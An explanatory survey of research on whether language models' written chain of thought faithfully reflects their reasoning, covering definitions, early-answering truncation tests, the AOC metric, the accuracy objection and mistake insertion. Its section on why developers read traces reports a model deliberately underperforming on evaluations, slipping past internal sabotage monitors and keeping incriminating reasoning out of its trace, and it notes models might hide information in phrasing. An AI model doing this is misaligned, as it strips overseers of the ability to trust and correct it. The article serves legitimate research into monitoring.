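# Judging the faithfulness of a whole chain of thought, and why the verdict cannot date the answer

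## What it means to judge a reasoning trace

Chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out between a question and its final answer. It began as a prompting technique. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that large models write out their own intermediate steps when the prompt includes worked examples, and that this helps them with complex arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. Developers have since trained reasoning models to write at length before they answer or act, with rewards that depend largely on the final answer. The written reasoning, or trace, reads like a report of how the model got its answer, and since 2023 researchers have tried to test whether it really is one.

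A short example, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, use, fixes the notation. The question q gives a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm and asks for its perimeter. A typical model writes six steps and then answers:

- x₁: the perimeter is the sum of the three sides
- x₂: two sides are 5 and 12, so the hypotenuse is missing
- x₃: the Pythagorean theorem gives the hypotenuse
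- x₄: its square is 25 + 144 = 169
- x₅: the hypotenuse is 13
- x₆: 5 + 12 + 13 = 30
- a: 30 cm

A trace x consists of steps x₁ to xₙ, and the final answer a follows xₙ. The first k steps are x₁ to xₖ, and k = 0 means the question alone. Studies define a step differently, so the same trace can have a different n in two studies. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats each sentence as a step, while *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits traces using rules based on line breaks, transition words and sentence ends.

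### Why developers read traces

The practical interest in judging reasoning traces comes mostly from oversight. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's trace, along with other relevant information, and flags suspicious interactions. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or review it more closely. Such monitors can catch misbehavior because misbehaving models often state their intent explicitly in the trace.

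Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why that might be so. The first is necessity. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models, each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through a fixed stack of layers, and a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only through a written token. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the trace at some point. The second reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to reason in writing even when they don't need to. The triangle question probably falls under propensity, since a capable model can work out or remember the answer without writing anything. Neither reason guarantees that the trace contains all the relevant reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity fragile. More reinforcement learning could make traces less readable as English, training on the text of the trace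 could teach models to make it look good, and new architectures might reason without words.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. These findings rest largely on tests in which the model was instructed to evade, and OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI still monitors the full record of Astra's internal use, including chains of thought, but concludes that auditing needs techniques beyond reading the trace.

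Researchers disagree about how accurate a trace has to be for this purpose. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) argues that a trace is useless for monitoring unless it is faithful to how the model got its answer. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, which summarises Lanham and colleagues' paper and a companion paper, calls oversight by reading "doomed" if the reasoning is unfaithful. Korbak and colleagues argue instead that a trace can be a valuable extra layer of safety without representing the whole process. They seem to be right about catching misbehaviour, because a monitor that finds a written plan to cheat has found evidence of misbehaviour even if the rest of the trace is inaccurate. Clearing a model is harder, because a harmless-looking trace is evidence of harmless reasoning only if harmful reasoning would have shown up in it. Korbak and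 colleagues themselves warn against a false sense of safety when the task does not force the model to think in writing.

People outside safety teams also read reasoning traces. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and estimated that 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, base a central claim on treating the trace as an account of the model's computation. The figures are rough because a language model classified the papers from excerpts, but they suggest that many researchers take for granted that the trace is faithful, which is what faithfulness tests are meant to check.

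### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

The usual definition of faithfulness is older than chain of thought. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses explanations of language-processing models in general. Many of these explanations were heat maps over the input words. It calls an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition that Lanham and colleagues later applied to reasoning traces. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their view, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off with a persuasive explanation unrelated to how the model made the prediction than with any other kind of explanation.

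The triangle shows that plausibility and faithfulness are separate properties. Textbooks often use triangles with sides 5, 12 and 13, so suppose that a model has memorised the perimeter and writes the six steps only because its training rewarded worked solutions. The trace is plausible and every line of it is true, but it is unfaithful. Now suppose that another model has learned the wrong rule that the hypotenuse is the sum of the legs, writes that it is 17, and answers 34. This trace will not convince anyone who remembers school geometry, but it may be a faithful record of what the model did.

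The example of the model that answers 34 also shows that faithfulness differs from correctness. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls a correct trace valid, meaning that each step is correct by the rules of the domain and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. A trace can reflect what the model relied on and still be invalid. A correct final answer is even weaker evidence of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that gives the hypotenuse as 16, later uses 13 without comment, and ends with the right perimeter. Following the written steps would have given 33, so some computation outside the text must have supplied the 13.

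Not everyone has kept correctness out of the definition. In an earlier version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a trace counted as faithful only if it was procedurally correct as well as accurate about the model's decision process. The 2026 version asks instead for a correct causal abstraction, meaning a simplified account that keeps the causally important parts of the computation and the relations between them. It lists four criteria:

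- causal relevance: altering a step, for instance by negating it, should make a difference to the answer
- causal dependence: the conclusion should come from the stated reasoning and not from some other source
- completeness: the trace should leave out no critical cause
- soundness: the steps should meet the standards of correct reasoning

A trace is incomplete if, for example, the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" and the model copies 32 into x₆ without mentioning where it came from. The revised paper contradicts itself on soundness. It says that a faithful trace need not be sound, since the model can itself reason incorrectly, but then calls all four criteria jointly necessary. The first position is better, because people want explanations of wrong answers at least as much as of right ones, and a definition that excludes every faithful record of a mistake is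 of little use for finding mistakes.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an evaluation of faithfulness should use neither human judgement of the explanation nor answer keys. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because they would not need one if they already understood the model, so their ratings measure plausibility. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on automatic detectors of unfaithful traces, treats the faithfulness of a single trace as a variable φ* that is 0 or 1 and depends on the model, the question and the trace. Researchers cannot observe φ* directly, so they have to approximate it, either by building cases where the trace ought to be unfaithful, such as a prompt with a decisive cue that the model does not mention, or by expert audit. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, an expert audit is a weak substitute unless the expert has evidence besides the text.

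### Post-hoc reasoning

The model that had memorised the perimeter produced post-hoc reasoning, which Lanham and colleagues define as reasoning generated after the conclusion is already established. The order of the text does not rule this out. The model always writes the trace x before the answer a, but it may have arrived at a before it wrote x₁, in which case the trace did not bring about the answer.

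Lanham and colleagues warn that a post-hoc trace is not necessarily unfaithful, nor an unfaithful one necessarily post-hoc. Suppose that a model, while reading q, squares the legs, adds the squares, takes the root and sums the sides, all in its internal activations, and then writes out those same operations in that order. The trace is post-hoc but accurate. That accuracy is not guaranteed, because the text makes no difference to the answer, so there is no strong reason to expect it to match the internal computation.

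Conversely, a model can need its trace to reach the answer even though the trace misdescribes how it got there. The extra tokens might give the model room for useful computation that has little to do with what the words mean. The model might also encode information for its own use in punctuation and phrasing, where a human reader cannot see it. Lanham and colleagues therefore claim only that reasoning has fewer ways of being unfaithful when it is not post-hoc.

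The caveat depends on which definition of faithfulness one starts from. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* requires the prompt q to influence the answer a only through the trace x. The model that worked everything out silently and then wrote an accurate record would fail this requirement, although it satisfies Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. Their definition concerns whether the trace accurately describes the model's reasoning, so a test of whether the trace influenced the answer can provide only indirect evidence of faithfulness in their sense.

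A trace can also be partly post-hoc. If the model arrives at 30 just after restating the two legs in x₂, only x₃ to x₆ are post-hoc.

### Three questions about a trace

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from running together three questions that call for different kinds of answer.

A method for judging whether a trace is suspect takes q, x and a together and returns one label or one score for the whole. *SIFT* defines each of its detectors this way, as a function that maps a model, a question and a trace to a number between 0 and 1.

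Judging a trace can also mean asking which steps affected the answer. This gives a value for each step, so the triangle trace would get six. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) divides earlier work roughly into methods that look at the whole chain and methods that look at single steps or the links between them. It also distinguishes two senses of influence. One is logical dependence, as when the addition in x₆ needs the 13 from x₅. The other is whether the model actually drew on x₅ when it wrote x₆, which only measurement can establish.

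The point at which the answer became fixed is a position k between 0 and n. Li and colleagues observe that most existing methods give a verdict on the whole response, which doesn't show when the answer became fixed. None of Barez and colleagues' four criteria requires a position either. The truncation test of Lanham and colleagues, which makes the model answer from x₁ to xₖ alone, comes closer to giving one.

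Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Suppose again that the model has arrived at 30 by the end of x₂. If an experimenter changes x₅ so that the hypotenuse is 14, the model may well carry the 14 forward and answer 31, so x₅ can change the answer even though the model had already reached one. Similarly, a detector can mark two traces as suspect with equal confidence when they were produced differently. In one, the model may have copied its answer from a hint before writing anything, while in the other it used most of the steps to work out its answer and padded out the rest.

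Results also differ in how many traces they cover. Models usually sample their text with some randomness, so one question can yield many traces; Lanham and colleagues drew 100 for each problem. If a test marks 20 of the 100 as suspect, the model's rate on that question is 20 per cent. The rate is useful for comparing models, tasks or training methods. A monitor deciding whether to block one response needs a verdict on that response, and the rate is only a starting estimate.

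In Liu and colleagues' measure, each response has its own quantities, and their average over the responses the model would produce equals the population figure. The individual values can't be recovered from that average. Some measures, such as accuracy with and without a trace, have no individual values because they are proportions, defined only for a set of questions or samples. Jacovi and Goldberg allowed for both levels when they asked researchers to replace the verdict "faithful or not" with degrees. A degree could apply to a model on a task, or to a region of similar inputs as small as a single input.

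## Early answering: cutting the trace short

If a model has already arrived at its answer by the second sentence of a trace, deleting the remaining sentences should not change its answer. Lanham and colleagues built a test on this idea in 2023 and called it early answering. Researchers still use it in 2026, often with small changes that affect what the score means. The models in the original experiments are several generations old, so the 2023 and 2024 results below do not describe current systems.

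### The procedure

The main experiments used a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant model trained with human feedback to be helpful. The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight public benchmarks. AQuA has algebra word problems, and LogiQA has logic questions from a Chinese civil-service exam. MMLU draws on exams in 57 subjects, while ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA cover school science. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and HellaSwag is a text-completion task that people find trivial.

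For each question, the procedure ran as follows:

1. The model wrote a trace after the words "Let's think step by step". The experimenters sampled 100 traces per question.
2. A fixed prompt then requested the single most likely answer, and the experimenters read off the probability that the model gave to each answer letter. Call the result aₙ, the answer after all n steps.
3. A standard piece of software split the trace into sentences, and each sentence counted as one step.
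4. The experimenters cut the trace after every step in turn. They kept nothing at all (k = 0), then x₁, then x₁ and x₂, and so on, and put each shortened trace where the full one had stood.
5. The same fixed prompt made the model answer at once, with no chance to write more reasoning. Call this forced answer aₖ.
6. They checked whether aₖ was the same as aₙ.

Early answering compares the model's answer at each cut with its own answer after the full trace, not with the answer key. A model that picks the same wrong option every time therefore counts as matching at every cut. The cut at k = 0 compares the model's answers with and without reasoning.

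These traces were very short by current standards. They averaged four sentences, and 89 per cent had between three and six, so a typical trace could be cut short at only four points.

### From the curve to the AOC

Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the forced answer matched the full-trace answer against the share of the trace the model was given. The curve always ends at 100 per cent, where the full-trace answer is compared with itself. If it starts near 100 and stays there, the model would have given the same answer however much of the trace it had read, whereas a curve that stays low until the last steps means the model needed most of the text to reach its answer. They plotted traces of different lengths separately, because two sentences are two thirds of a three-sentence trace but only one third of a six-sentence one.

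The area over the curve (AOC) is the area between the curve and the 100 per cent line. For a single trace, a simple convention is to take the share of mismatches over the cuts from 0 to n − 1:

AOC = (number of cuts k, from 0 to n − 1, at which aₖ ≠ aₙ) / n

Take an invented question. Pens come in packs of 6, a pack costs £3, and Nina needs 40 pens. How much does she pay: (A) £18, (B) £20, (C) £21 or (D) £24? Suppose that the model writes four steps and that the forced answers come out like this:

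| Cut k | Last step that the model sees | Forced answer | Same as full trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | B | no |
| 1 | 40 divided by 6 is 6, remainder 4 | B | no |
| 2 | The shop doesn't split packs, so Nina needs 7 | C | yes |
| 3 | 7 × £3 = £21 | C | yes |
| 4 | The correct answer is (C) | C | yes, by definition |

Two of the four cuts before the full trace give a different answer, so the AOC is 2/4 = 0.5. Another convention joins the points of the curve with straight lines and measures the area above them. It gives the same trace 0.375, because the line already rises towards a match between k = 1 and k = 2. AOC values from two papers are comparable only if both use the same convention.

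To get one number for a whole benchmark, Lanham and colleagues computed an AOC for each trace length and weighted it by the fraction of traces with that length. For example, half the traces might have four steps and an AOC of 0.5, 30 per cent three steps and an AOC of 0.2, and 20 per cent five steps and an AOC of 0.4. The benchmark's AOC would then be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.39. Under the mismatch convention, this weighted sum equals the plain average of the individual trace scores, so it doesn't show which cuts produced the mismatches.

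Some of the mismatches are sampling noise. All 100 traces for a question share the same answer at k = 0, because the prompts are identical once the trace is removed. If 60 of those traces end in C and 40 in B, the answer at k = 0 cannot match all of them, whatever role the reasoning played.

### Results on the eight benchmarks

The scores varied widely between benchmarks. The accuracies below are percentages, and the gain is the change in percentage points when the model reasons first.

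| Benchmark | AOC | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 28 | 43 | 15.32 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 42 | 43 | 1.02 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 68 | 71 | 3.77 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 71 | 66 | −4.69 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 59 | 63 | 4.38 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 82 | 84 | 2.71 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 88 | 90 | 2.28 |
| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 96 | 96 | 0.77 |

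Reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10 per cent of the time on the three school-science benchmarks, but more than 60 per cent of the time on AQuA. On AQuA, forced answers seldom matched the final one until the last two steps. Lanham and colleagues concluded that the AQuA traces contained little post-hoc reasoning and the science traces contained a lot.

They were surprised that the AOC had so little to do with how much the reasoning helped. LogiQA has the second-highest AOC but almost no gain in accuracy, so its traces moved the model away from correct answers nearly as often as towards them. On HellaSwag, reasoning lowered the model's accuracy, yet the AOC is higher than on four benchmarks where reasoning helped. They concluded that a trace may be faithful even when it doesn't improve performance.

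Eight rows are too few to give strong support to a claim about correlation. The ordinary correlation coefficient between AOC and gain is about 0.7, but it falls to about −0.1 without AQuA. Accuracy without reasoning predicts the AOC much better, with a coefficient of about −0.94. The more questions the model could answer without a trace, the less difference the trace made. Lanham and colleagues suggested this explanation for AQuA and LogiQA, and it became the main criticism of the measure a few months later.

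Li and colleagues found a similar result on newer models. They computed an early commitment rate, the share of cases in which the model's internal probability for its answer passes a threshold by the middle of the trace. Across 14 comparisons, this rate had no significant relation to how useful the reasoning was.

### Model size and addition problems

Lanham and colleagues next looked for models whose reasoning would score better on the benchmarks with a low AOC. They expected larger models to do worse, since a model that can confidently predict the answer on its own needs the trace less. To save computation, they kept only the cut at k = 0 and measured how often the answer was the same with and without reasoning. They justified this by noting that the same-answer rate ranks the benchmarks in much the same order as the full AOC.

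The models were Anthropic assistants ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. On seven of the eight benchmarks, the 13-billion-parameter (13B) model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175B model did, and on most benchmarks the rate of change fell steadily between those two sizes. Models smaller than 13B also changed their answers less often than the 13B model on every benchmark except AQuA and LogiQA. The same-answer rate therefore forms a rough V when plotted against size, with its lowest point at 13B. Lanham and colleagues suspected that the smallest models could not yet use a trace, because these models gained little or no accuracy from writing one.

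Lanham and colleagues checked for inverse scaling, a trend in which larger models do worse, on addition problems of controlled difficulty. The models added 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits each and wrote out the total instead of choosing a letter. The two smallest models often failed to give an integer, so their results do not count. Among the others, the same-answer rate rose with model size on every version of the task, and at any given size it was higher on the easier versions.

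Lanham and colleagues concluded from both sets of results that a model's reasoning on a task tends to be faithful only if the model is capable enough to use a trace but not so capable that it can do without one. They therefore suggested that someone who needs a faithful explanation, for instance in medicine, may have to use a less capable model than the best one available, especially on easy tasks.

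### The accuracy objection

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, tested whether the V appears outside Anthropic's models. They could not use the original series because Anthropic did not offer outsiders the full range of sizes, so they ran the same benchmarks on three families of openly available models: Llama 2 (7B to 70B parameters), FLAN-T5 and the larger FLAN-UL2 (77M to 20B), and Pythia DPO (70M to 2.8B).

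The Pythia models reproduced the V, but the left arm appeared because the smallest model chose the same letter regardless of the question. It gave the same answer with and without reasoning on all the ARC Easy questions in the sample and got 22.8 per cent of them right, about what guessing would achieve. On TruthfulQA, where the original file always lists the correct answer as A, it scored 100 per cent without reasoning. We can't use a same-answer rate of 100 per cent from such a model to judge whether its reasoning was post-hoc.

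To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options and measured how often the model chose the same letter again when answering without reasoning. They then divided the same-answer rate by this figure:

normalised rate = (share of questions with the same answer with and without reasoning) / (share with the same letter before and after shuffling)

A model that always says A gets 1/1 = 1, and a model that guesses at random among four options gets 0.25/0.25, which is also 1. This correction made the V for the Pythia models much shallower, but it introduced a new problem, a strong correlation with accuracy. Before normalising, the same-answer rate had almost no linear relation to accuracy (R² = 0.025, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Afterwards R² was 0.740, so most of the variation in the supposed unfaithfulness of models' reasoning could be predicted from their accuracy.

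The correction itself produces some of that relation. When the options are shuffled, a model that always finds the right answer picks whichever letter that answer now has, so with four options it repeats its letter only a quarter of the time. Its normalised rate is 1/0.25 = 4, compared with 1 for the guesser. But the division can't explain all of the relation. In an alternative analysis, Bentham and colleagues left it out and gave the options in one order with reasoning and a different order without it. Accuracy then fitted the same-answer rate even more closely, with an R² of 0.862.

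The two also go together for a more basic reason. Each question has one correct option, so a model that is right both with and without reasoning has given the same answer twice. If it is right on p per cent of questions without reasoning and q per cent with it, the same-answer rate must be at least p + q − 100. On ARC Easy, Anthropic's 175B model was right 96 per cent of the time either way, so its same-answer rate had to be at least about 92 per cent. The finding that reasoning rarely changed its answers there follows almost entirely from the accuracy figures. On AQuA, where the model was right 28 per cent of the time without reasoning and 43 per cent with it, the accuracies set no minimum.

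The objection about letters doesn't apply to the addition problems, which have no answer letters for a model to prefer, but the objection about accuracy applies fully. Two wrong totals seldom match, so the same-answer rate on these problems mostly measures how often the model can add the numbers correctly without writing anything down. Larger models can do this more often, and every model can do it more often when there are fewer numbers to add.

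The evidence supports a narrower scaling claim than the original. Larger Llama 2 models tended to give the same answer with and without reasoning more often than smaller ones, both before and after the correction. In the uncorrected results, the rate rose between the 7B and 70B versions on five of the eight benchmarks, for example from 76 to 92 per cent on ARC Easy. It fell on AQuA and MMLU and hardly changed on TruthfulQA. Bentham and colleagues accept this as support for inverse scaling in the measure, but they found nothing special about 13B. The rise began below 7B in Llama 2 and at about 1B in Pythia DPO. They also did not find that the best size depended on difficulty. The 13B Llama 2 model had the lowest same-answer rate on both two-digit and three-digit sums, although with only three sizes to compare they could easily have missed a shift.

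The scaling result is therefore best read as showing that more capable models can answer more of these questions without writing anything first. It doesn't establish whether the traces they do write are accurate. Bentham and colleagues object to the idea that higher accuracy automatically makes a model's reasoning less faithful, and they advise against using the rate of changed answers as a measure of faithfulness. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly kept the same answer on questions where they already held a strong belief, while unfaithful reasoning was more common where their beliefs were weak. If that holds generally, treating a high same-answer rate as a sign of unfaithfulness would flag the questions where unfaithful reasoning is less common.

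### When the trace already contains the answer

The same-answer rate uses only the cut at k = 0. The later cuts of the full test have a different weakness. Lanham and colleagues note that their model almost always states its final answer in the last steps of the trace. In the pens example, x₃ already contains the figure £21 and x₄ names option C. A model given either step can copy the answer from the text, so a match at that point would occur whether or not the earlier reasoning had affected the answer.

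*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) shows how much a stated answer can matter. In a test on commonsense questions, the last step of each trace stated the answer, and the step before it gave supporting reasoning. A small open model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, had an accuracy of 0.82 with the full trace. Corrupting the final step lowered accuracy to 0.29, while corrupting the step before it had no measurable effect.

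The right-hand end of the early-answering curve carries little information once the trace has stated its answer. The problem is worst for short traces. If a four-sentence trace gives its answer in the third sentence and repeats it in the fourth, only the cuts at 0, 1 and 2 can reveal anything about how the model reached it, and the match at k = 3 lowers the AOC regardless. A trace that states its answer at the start and then defends it will get a low AOC for the same mechanical reason, but that score is arguably deserved, because the rest of the text came after the conclusion.

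One remedy is to record when the answer first appears in the text. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) does this for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. At each cut, it reports the model's accuracy and the share of shortened traces that already contain the correct answer. That share is bound to be high near the end, so the early cuts are the informative ones. If the model answers correctly before the answer appears in the text, it must have computed the answer internally or memorized it. On a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, such cases accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy at early and intermediate cuts.

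### Comparing ways of prompting

Researchers can also use early answering to compare methods of eliciting reasoning from one model, which avoids some of the trouble with model size. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, the companion paper to Lanham and colleagues' study. They tested a model with the same base as Claude 1.3, an Anthropic assistant of that year, on 300 questions from each of four benchmarks.

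They compared ordinary chain of thought with two methods that break the question into subquestions. One of their example questions is whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes the subquestions and their answers in one continuous text, which here states that The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004. In factored decomposition, the model answers each subquestion in a separate context that leaves out the original question, and a final prompt then combines that question with the collected answers. The separation is supposed to stop the model from slanting a subanswer towards a conclusion it already favours. Each subquestion and its answer together count as one step.

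The score was again the area above the curve, this time with straight lines between the points and on a percentage scale, and it averaged over traces of every length and all four benchmarks:

| Method | Sensitivity to truncation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 10.8 | 86.0 |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 11.7 | 85.6 |
| Factored decomposition | 20.5 | 81.8 |

Radhakrishnan and colleagues read this as evidence that factored decomposition makes the model rely more on what it has written, with some loss of accuracy. Because every row uses the same model and questions, differences in ability explain this gap less easily than they explain the differences between model sizes. But the methods produce different kinds of text, and a step can be a sentence or a question with its answer, depending on the method. Two of the four benchmarks also had only yes-or-no questions, on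 which a model that has read nothing will match its later answer about half the time by chance. That lowers every score in the table, so the scores are hard to compare with Lanham and colleagues' AOC values.

Truncating the reasoning had similar effects on chain-of-thought decomposition and ordinary chain of thought, but inserting mistakes did not. When the experimenters inserted mistakes, the model changed its answers about three times as often with chain-of-thought decomposition as with ordinary chain of thought. A model can evidently be sensitive to an error in its trace without needing the whole trace to reach its answer.

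### Scores for a single trace

All the results so far are averages over many traces. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapted the test to score each trace separately. They cut the trace after each step in turn and looked for the first step i at which the forced answer matches the full-trace answer. The score is i/N, where N is the number of steps, and they interpret it as the fraction of the reasoning that is faithful. The pens trace first matches at step 2 of 4, so it scores 2/4 = 0.5, the same as its AOC.

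The agreement is a coincidence of that example. Suppose instead that the forced answers at cuts 0 to 4 had been B, C, B, B, C. The first match comes at step 1, which gives a score of 1/4 = 0.25. The AOC counts mismatches at cuts 0, 2 and 3 and comes to 0.75. The forced answer was C after the first step, perhaps by luck, and then went back to B for two steps. A score based on the first match treats the answer as reached at step 1, even though it changes at the next cut. Because the procedure starts at step 1, it also gives the same score to a model that needed the first step and one that needed no reasoning.

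Lobo and colleagues studied how fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, affects a model's reasoning. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical, commonsense and mathematical questions. They mainly report match rates after 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the steps, so even here the published evidence is mostly about groups of traces. Fine-tuning made little difference to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. For Llama-3-8B, training on commonsense questions and on one of the medical sets generally raised the match rates, which they took as a decline in faithfulness.

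Their examples suggest a simpler interpretation. After fine-tuning, the Llama model responded to a question about a patient with an inflamed eye by repeating, step after step, that the patient had pain and blurry vision and that this was serious. Cutting such a trace after the second step removes only repetition, so the answer will stay the same. The match rate correctly shows that the later steps contributed nothing, but the model had stopped reasoning in writing, which is a different failure from misreporting a process that took place.

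GPT-4 kept giving the same final answer even when its trace was cut early, and Lobo and colleagues took this as confirmation that larger models reason less faithfully. But its traces for school mathematics often had only two steps. Cuts at 25, 50 and 75 per cent can't fall in three different places in a two-step trace, so the shape of the curve means very little. Bentham and colleagues' objection also applies, since GPT-4 was the most capable model in the comparison.

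*LIFT* (2025), a method for training models to write more faithful traces, replaces the yes-or-no match with a change in probability. For step i it takes the log-probability of the answer after the full trace and subtracts its log-probability after the steps before i:

sᵢ = log p(a | q, x₁ … xₙ) − log p(a | q, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the model in the pens example gives option C a probability of 0.98 after the full trace, 0.20 after x₁ and 0.90 after x₂. With natural logarithms, s₂ = log(0.98/0.20) ≈ 1.59 and s₃ = log(0.98/0.90) ≈ 0.09. The drop from s₂ to s₃ shows that x₂ produced most of the rise from 0.20 to 0.98, and it would appear even if C had been the most likely option throughout. Each value sᵢ measures the combined effect of step i and everything after it, so one step's contribution is the difference between neighbouring values.

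### Reasoning models

None of the models in the 2023 and 2024 studies had been trained with the kind of reinforcement learning that now teaches models to reason at length. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran a fairly direct successor to the with-and-without comparison on eight open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They chose mainly multiple-choice tasks on which reasoning is known to help little, such as commonsense questions, and added a set of graduate-level science questions.

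Three of the models were ordinary instruction-tuned assistants, and reasoning changed their answers in 25 per cent of cases on average. It changed the answers of Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, which were trained to reason with reinforcement learning, in 24 per cent of cases. The other three were distilled models, which learn by imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model, and they changed their answers 65 per cent of the time. All three groups include 32B models, so training matters a great deal, and size alone cannot predict how much a model depends on its trace. Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B changed their answers about as rarely as the ordinary assistants, but their changes were more often from a wrong answer to a right one.

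Lewis-Lim and colleagues are more careful than the 2023 study about what an unchanged answer means. A model might start with B, use its trace to consider C and D seriously, and return to B, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the reasoning was empty. They therefore also tracked the probability of the final answer after each step. In Qwen3-32B it stayed mostly flat, as one would expect if the model were using the trace to justify an answer it already had. In QwQ-32B it moved more, even when the first and last answers were the same.

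In the distilled models, the probability often jumped near the end of the trace, frequently on the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this to suggest that the whole trace was necessary. That seems too strong, because the last step often just states the answer. A jump there shows that the model had not settled on that answer when forced to answer earlier, but it doesn't show that every earlier step helped to produce it.

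Later studies have kept the method of cutting and forcing an answer but changed what they count:

- *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports an early-answering AOC with a cut at every 20 per cent of the trace, and measures accuracy at each cut instead of agreement with the model's own final answer. This brings the answer key back in. A model that is stubbornly wrong at every cut would have an AOC of 0 in the original test, while the area above its accuracy curve is as large as possible.
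- Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the traces of three current open reasoning models after every sentence and find that the answer settles nearer the middle than the end on average. They first discard every trace for a question that the model answers correctly without reasoning. Those are exactly the cases that dominated the low-AOC benchmarks of 2023, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

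A different kind of measurement gives the inverse-scaling claim some support. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from a model's internal activations, on the DeepSeek-R1 family. On MMLU questions, the probes predicted the answer more accurately at the beginning of the trace in larger models, although the 7B, 14B and 32B versions were much alike. Forced answering also improved relative to the probes as the models grew. One possible reason is that the cut makes a model answer when it would have kept writing, and this interruption may disrupt larger models less. If so, some of the size trend in early answering comes from the test itself.

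## Changing the text: mistakes, deleted steps, paraphrase and filler

Early answering removes the end of a trace. Researchers can also change what is in the trace and see whether the answer changes with it. Lanham and colleagues ran three tests of this kind in 2023, each aimed at one way in which a trace could fail to explain an answer:

| Edit | Possibility under test | Result that would support it |
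|---|---|---|
| Insert a mistake | The reasoning is post-hoc, so its content makes no difference | The answer stays the same |
| Reword the trace | The phrasing carries information that human readers can't see | Accuracy falls |
| Replace the trace with dots | The extra tokens help by giving the model room to compute, whatever the words mean | Accuracy rises without any reasoning |

A good result on one test rules out at most one kind of failure, and Lanham and colleagues did not treat any such result as proof of faithfulness. Other researchers have since applied similar edits to single steps.

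### Adding mistakes

To insert a mistake, Lanham and colleagues had a pretrained language model, not trained as an assistant, write a wrong version of one sentence from a trace. They kept the steps before that sentence, replaced it with the wrong version and deleted everything after it. The assistant that had written the original trace then continued from the mistake and gave a final answer. If this matched the answer after the original trace, the mistake had made no difference. The researchers judged at least 80 per cent of the inserted mistakes to be plausible.

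Their example is an AQuA question about an invented people, the Huhulians. Thirty per cent of Huhulians own at least one television, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. What percentage of all Huhulians own at least four? The original trace multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 and gets 7.2 per cent, option D. The mistaken sentence changes 24 per cent to 20 per cent. Continuing from there, the model calculates 6 per cent, which is not among the options, and chooses C, 4.67 per cent. In this test, the changed answer counts as a sign that the model was using its trace.

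Lanham and colleagues write that a model in this position often picks the option closest to its result, and they cite this trace as an example. But 7.2 is closer to 6 than 4.67 is, so if the model had chosen the closest option, it would have gone back to D. The test would then have recorded an unchanged answer, even though the model had carried the mistake through all its arithmetic. Multiple-choice options can therefore hide the effect of a small numerical error.

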